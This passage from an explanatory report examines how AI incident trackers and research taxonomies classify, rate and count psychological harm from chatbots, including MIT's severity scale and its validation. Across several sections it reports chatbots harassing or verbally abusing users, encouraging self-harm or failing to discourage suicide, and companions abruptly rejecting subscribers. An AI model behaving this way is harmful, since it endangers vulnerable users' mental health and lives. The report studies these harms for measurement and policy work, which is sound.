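Mylius separated listing harms from rating them because commentary in the original reports had contributed to wrong ratings. The tool also stores a short justification for each decision, so a reader can see why an incident got its score. This design probably works better for physical injuries than for distress. A reporter may convey a user's fear in a quotation or an aside, and if the model doesn't list it as a harm in the first step, the second step can't rate it.

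The original scale had ten categories based on CSET's. MIT has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. Each category has five levels, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", and one incident can score in several categories. A company called Arcola AI now runs the pipeline.

The addition is recent. In *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026) analyzed the tracker's data as of June 10, 2026, when it covered 1,498 incidents and still had only the ten original categories. To help policymakers decide which harms to tackle first, they measured how concentrated the severity ratings were within each category. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms ranked highest. Their introduction mentions psychological loss as an example of AI harm, but they couldn't rank it because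 the data still had no column for it as a result of CSET's 2023 decision.

MIT's written description of the scale does not define psychological harm or explain how the levels differ. The older categories are better documented. Mylius describes their criteria as quantifiable, and MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the tracker, has published a table of severity levels for ten categories, but psychological harm is not among them. Physical harm has obvious units, such as the number of people injured or killed. Distress could be measured by its duration, the need for treatment or the number of people affected, and these measures would rank the same incidents differently.

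MIT's written pages don't give a count either. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative, the tracker's interactive charts let users filter incidents by severity within a single category, so a reader could produce a count. But the lowest severity level, "negligible," includes incidents with no reported harm of that type. Including that level would count nearly every incident, while excluding it would leave out cases of mild distress.

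### Does the model agree with experts?

MIT says that the tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. It promises an article supporting this, but the article doesn't seem to have appeared. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, another of the project's pages, says that a systematic validation study "has not yet been completed".

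The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a pilot study that comes closest to the promised evidence. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated 10 incidents, then discussed their differences and reached a consensus. The researchers compared eight language models' ratings with that consensus. On harm severity, several models agreed with the consensus at least as well as the two reviewers had agreed with each other.

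That is a low bar, because the reviewers' agreement on severity was only 0.31, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The comparison also favors the models somewhat, because they had to match labels that two people had discussed, whereas the human score compares two first attempts.

In the pilot, reviewers rated only the ten original categories, which do not include psychological harm. Only one of the incidents came from the human-computer interaction domain, where MIT classifies overreliance on chatbots. The claim about expert agreement may well be true of the original categories, but nobody has published evidence that it is true of psychological harm.

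In 2025, Mylius estimated from spot checks that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and found that such differences were more common in qualitative categories. Psychological harm is highly qualitative, so its ratings may differ from a human's more often. The MIT team plans a larger validation study and will then reclassify the whole database, so the scores may change.

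### Labels for injuries and labels for causes

Besides the harm scores, the tracker gives each incident a label from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts risks into seven domains and about two dozen subdomains. The AI Incident Database shows these labels too. Mylius points out that the labels describe types of risk rather than harm, so the tracker needed a separate harm scale.

The difference is clearest when several schemes label similar events:

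| Event | Scheme | Label | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual harassment by Replika | MIT risk subdomains | Exposure to toxic content | Cause |
| Suicide after conversations on Chai | MIT risk subdomains | Overreliance and unsafe use | Cause |
| Suicide of the Character.AI user | Jiao and colleagues, type of harm | Loss of life | Injury |
| Suicide of the Character.AI user | Jiao and colleagues, type of failure | Overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design | Cause |
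| Psychosis and suicides linked to chatbots | OECD monitor | Physical (death) and psychological | Injury |

A researcher using MIT's subdomains to find psychological harm would have to search at least two of them, and would still pick up cases of people relying on bad legal advice from a chatbot. Counting the whole human-computer interaction domain wouldn't work either, because it had only 42 of the 1,498 incidents in the June 2026 data and leaves out cases like the Replika harassment.

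Some psychological harm fits neither subdomain well. In incident 450, workers in Nairobi reported lasting trauma after labeling graphic sexual and violent text for ChatGPT's safety systems, though their employer, Sama, disputed parts of their accounts. The workers weren't relying on a chatbot, and they read the text to help build a filter, but a label for psychological harm itself would still cover their case.

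The monitor run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has a label for psychological harm. The monitor automatically groups news reports into incidents and tags them with types of harm. In the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises* (2025), the machine-written explanation treats psychosis symptoms as a mental health injury and counts the event as an incident because the use of AI harmed people's health. The monitor thus treats psychological harm as a harm to the person and lists it next to death.

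Coders do seem to agree more easily on labels for causes. Allmendinger and colleagues used MIT's subdomains to code 9,001 incidents from three databases, including the AIID and the OECD monitor. Two language models agreed almost perfectly on the subdomain, with scores of 0.88 to 0.90. These scores aren't directly comparable with the 0.31 for human ratings of severity, since two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. But the high agreement fits CSET's experience that annotators struggle most when judging what somebody felt. Because the subdomains label causes, the coded incidents give no total for psychological harm.

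### Counts of children and of conversations

Jiao and colleagues collected 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving minors and found that psychological harm was the main harm to the child in 409 of them, or 31%. Only one category was more common, sexualization and other harms to dignity and identity, with 475 incidents. Two people coded each incident, and their agreement on harm categories was respectable, at 0.73 on a similar scale. But 1,143 of the incidents came from the OECD monitor and just 47 came from the AIID, so this is not mainly a count of AIID incidents.

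Jiao and colleagues coded only one harm to the individual child per incident, so some of the worst cases were not counted as psychological harm. They coded the Character.AI suicide as loss of life, and fake nude images of Spanish schoolgirls as harm to dignity, reasoning that the harm lay in how others saw the girls. CSET's first edition and the MIT tracker both allow several harms per incident, which avoids this problem. Jiao and colleagues later list the Character.AI case as a typical example of psychological harm, although it is not among the 409 incidents they coded that way.

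The category is also broad because it counts exposure to toxic content, which is the specific harm in 62 of the 409 incidents. Exposure describes what a child saw, so the child's reaction has to be inferred. CSET's annotators seem to have made the same inference about YouTube Kids.

Mengesha and colleagues, including Mylius and the AIID's founder, Sean McGregor, studied the narrower question of how often chatbots encourage suicide or self-harm, or fail to discourage it, when US users seek support. A language model found two matching incidents in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Only six of the 12 were about individual people. The others were safety tests or general reports, such as OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking.

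The OECD monitor gave 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general reports, the researchers had one case left for 2024 and three for 2025. The nearly tenfold increase in the raw figures mostly reflects news coverage.

The researchers then used OpenAI's published figures and data on chatbot use to estimate that the real number of such conversations was roughly 2.4 million in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of conversations in which people sought this kind of support grew faster, from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with a bad response fell from about 60% to 33%.

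These estimates are rough. OpenAI measured its failure rates on deliberately challenging conversations, which probably makes ordinary ones look worse than they are, and the researchers assumed that other companies' chatbots behave like ChatGPT. Even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, it would still be tens of thousands a year, compared with a dozen entries in the database. The estimates also count what chatbots did, so a user who was unharmed by a bad answer counts as much as one who was driven to despair. Mengesha and colleagues conclude that surveys and data from the companies have to replace incident reports for harm this private.

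### Finer categories from research on chatbots

Two research taxonomies offer more detail than any of these schemes. In *From Lived Experience to Insight* (2025), Chandra and colleagues surveyed 283 people with experience of mental health problems about their use of conversational AI, then held workshops with experts who also had such experience. The resulting taxonomy lists 19 AI behaviors, 21 negative psychological impacts and 15 contexts, which are user circumstances that affect how a conversation goes. Recording the context can help explain why the same chatbot reply is harmless to one person and dangerous to another.

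In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2025), Zhang and colleagues analyzed 35,390 conversation excerpts that Replika users had posted in a Reddit community. They found six kinds of harmful behavior: relational transgression, harassment, verbal abuse, encouragement of self-harm, misinformation and privacy violations. They also distinguished the roles a chatbot can play, from committing the harm itself to enabling a user who has already started. Users chose which excerpts to post, so the numbers are weak evidence of how often Replika behaves this way.

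An incident coder could record behavior, impact and context separately, as Chandra and colleagues do, and also record the chatbot's role, as Zhang and colleagues do. For the Replika subscribers whose companions suddenly rejected them, the behavior might count as a relational transgression and the impact would be grief.

Filling in the fields would be harder. News reports usually quote the chatbot's most shocking lines, which is enough to code its behavior. They include less about the impact unless the user gives an interview or dies, and they seldom contain context such as a history of depression or a lack of friends. Lawsuits sometimes include long transcripts, but the plaintiffs' lawyers choose them to support a claim.
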